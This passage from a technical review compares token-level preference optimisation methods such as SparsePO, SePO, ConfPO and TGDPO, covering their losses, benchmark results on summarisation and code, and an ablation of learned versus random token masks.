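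The researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At a similar level of diversity, SparsePO's summaries matched the reference summaries more closely than the baselines' did. They did worse on a measure that combines faithfulness to the source with diversity. All the differences shrank as sampling became more random and disappeared at a temperature of 1. Some of the differences may come from SparsePO's looser penalty, since it used β = 0.1 and the other methods used 0.5.

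To test SparsePO on code, the researchers trained StarCoder-1B on programs that passed or failed tests for 183 problems. On the 500 test problems of MBPP, SparsePO with a shared mask produced at least one working program in 100 attempts for 64.8% of problems, compared with 62.4% for DPO, a difference of 12 problems. With a single attempt, DPO did slightly better than SparsePO, and SimPO did best. On HumanEval, a separate benchmark, DPO solved 46.3% of problems within 100 attempts, and the masked methods solved between 42.1% and 44.5%. The researchers think masks help less with code because a program's correctness depends on nearly all of its tokens.

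Christopoulou and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025. In the new abstract, they no longer claim that the method improves reasoning, only that it doesn't harm it. They report win-rate gains of 10 points for summarisation and 3 for dialogue. Win rates test preference training more directly than the earlier benchmarks, but the abstract omits the opponent and the judge.

### Selecting tokens with another model

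SePO, the method of Yang and colleagues, makes an all-or-nothing choice about each token. It first trains an "oracle" model with DPO on part of the dataset, then scores every token by the log-ratio between the oracle and its starting model. From each preferred response SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores, and from each rejected response the 30% with the lowest. The policy then learns from these tokens alone. Its loss is the average of

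−log σ( u_high(y_w) − u_low(y_l) )

where u_high and u_low are the policy's average log-probabilities for the selected tokens, multiplied by a constant. The loss needs no reference policy, which saves memory, and the averaging reduces the advantage of long answers.

SePO needs an extra round of training for the oracle, whereas SparsePO learns its masks in a single run. However, Yang and colleagues report that the oracle can be small, selecting tokens for policies with up to 16.8 times as many parameters. They also report that SePO beat competing methods on three benchmarks.

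The theoretical case for the oracle has two weaknesses. The paper shows that DPO's log-ratios divide a response's reward among its tokens, but comparisons of whole responses determine only the total. Many other divisions have the same total, so the highest-scoring tokens need not be the ones raters cared about. The paper also argues that an oracle trained on a random subset of the data gives a cautious estimate of the reward. The proof assumes that the oracle's policy matches the full-data policy on average, which random sampling alone doesn't guarantee.

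Because SePO selects different tokens depending on which response won, its loss is not a difference between two values of one score. It still implies a ranking. The loss is lower with y as the winner than with y' as the winner exactly when

u_high(y) + u_low(y) > u_high(y') + u_low(y')

Each side depends on one response only, so the sum acts as a score, and SePO cannot represent a cycle either.

### Simpler scores and more complicated ones

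Later methods do not use the oracle. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) scores tokens by the difference in log-probability between the current policy and a reference model, and examines whether stronger reference models make this score more accurate. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) chooses tokens using only the policy's confidence, so it requires no additional model or computation.

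*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* criticises existing methods for relying on predicted probabilities or simplistic weights, and combines several signals in a hybrid weight. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its weights on optimal transport, a technique for finding the closest overall match between two collections. If a method calculates its weights by matching the two responses to each other, a response's score can change depending on which response it is compared with, and the proof for SparsePO no longer applies. That alone would not make the method good at learning cyclic preferences, because its weights would depend on the wording of the two responses, not on a pattern of preferences.

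Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, suspect that passages that are identical or similar in both responses blur DPO's training signal. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, study the weakness mentioned earlier, that a margin-based loss does not determine the probability of each response. Token weights can reduce the influence of shared passages, but SparsePO and SePO still train on a margin.

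Sparsity can also apply to a model's internal features rather than to tokens. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* constrains these features, using a network that describes the model's activations with only a few active features at a time.

The source of the token scores can greatly affect the results. *TGDPO* uses an existing model's token-level rewards to guide DPO. In one set-up, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.8% with rewards from a DPO model and 26.9% with rewards from a SimPO model. TDPO, which has no such guidance, scored 11.0%. The large gain may come from information the SimPO model had already learned, so it doesn't show that token weighting caused the improvement.

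Christopoulou and colleagues ran a more direct test, replacing the learned token weights with random ones while training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on about 7,000 comparisons. They also tried a binary mask, which counts each token fully or not at all.

| Mask | Average of all tests | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 8.14 | 4.28 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 7.51 | 4.54 |
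| Learned, binary | 7.01 | 4.37 |

The learned mask has the highest overall average, but only because of its lead on IFEval. On the other five tests, the random mask beat it on four, and the binary mask has a higher average. The learned mask also benefited from tuning, since its 8.14 is the best result from five settings of weight decay, which keeps the mask's parameters small. The other four settings scored between 7.46 and 7.89, and the worst fell slightly below the random mask.
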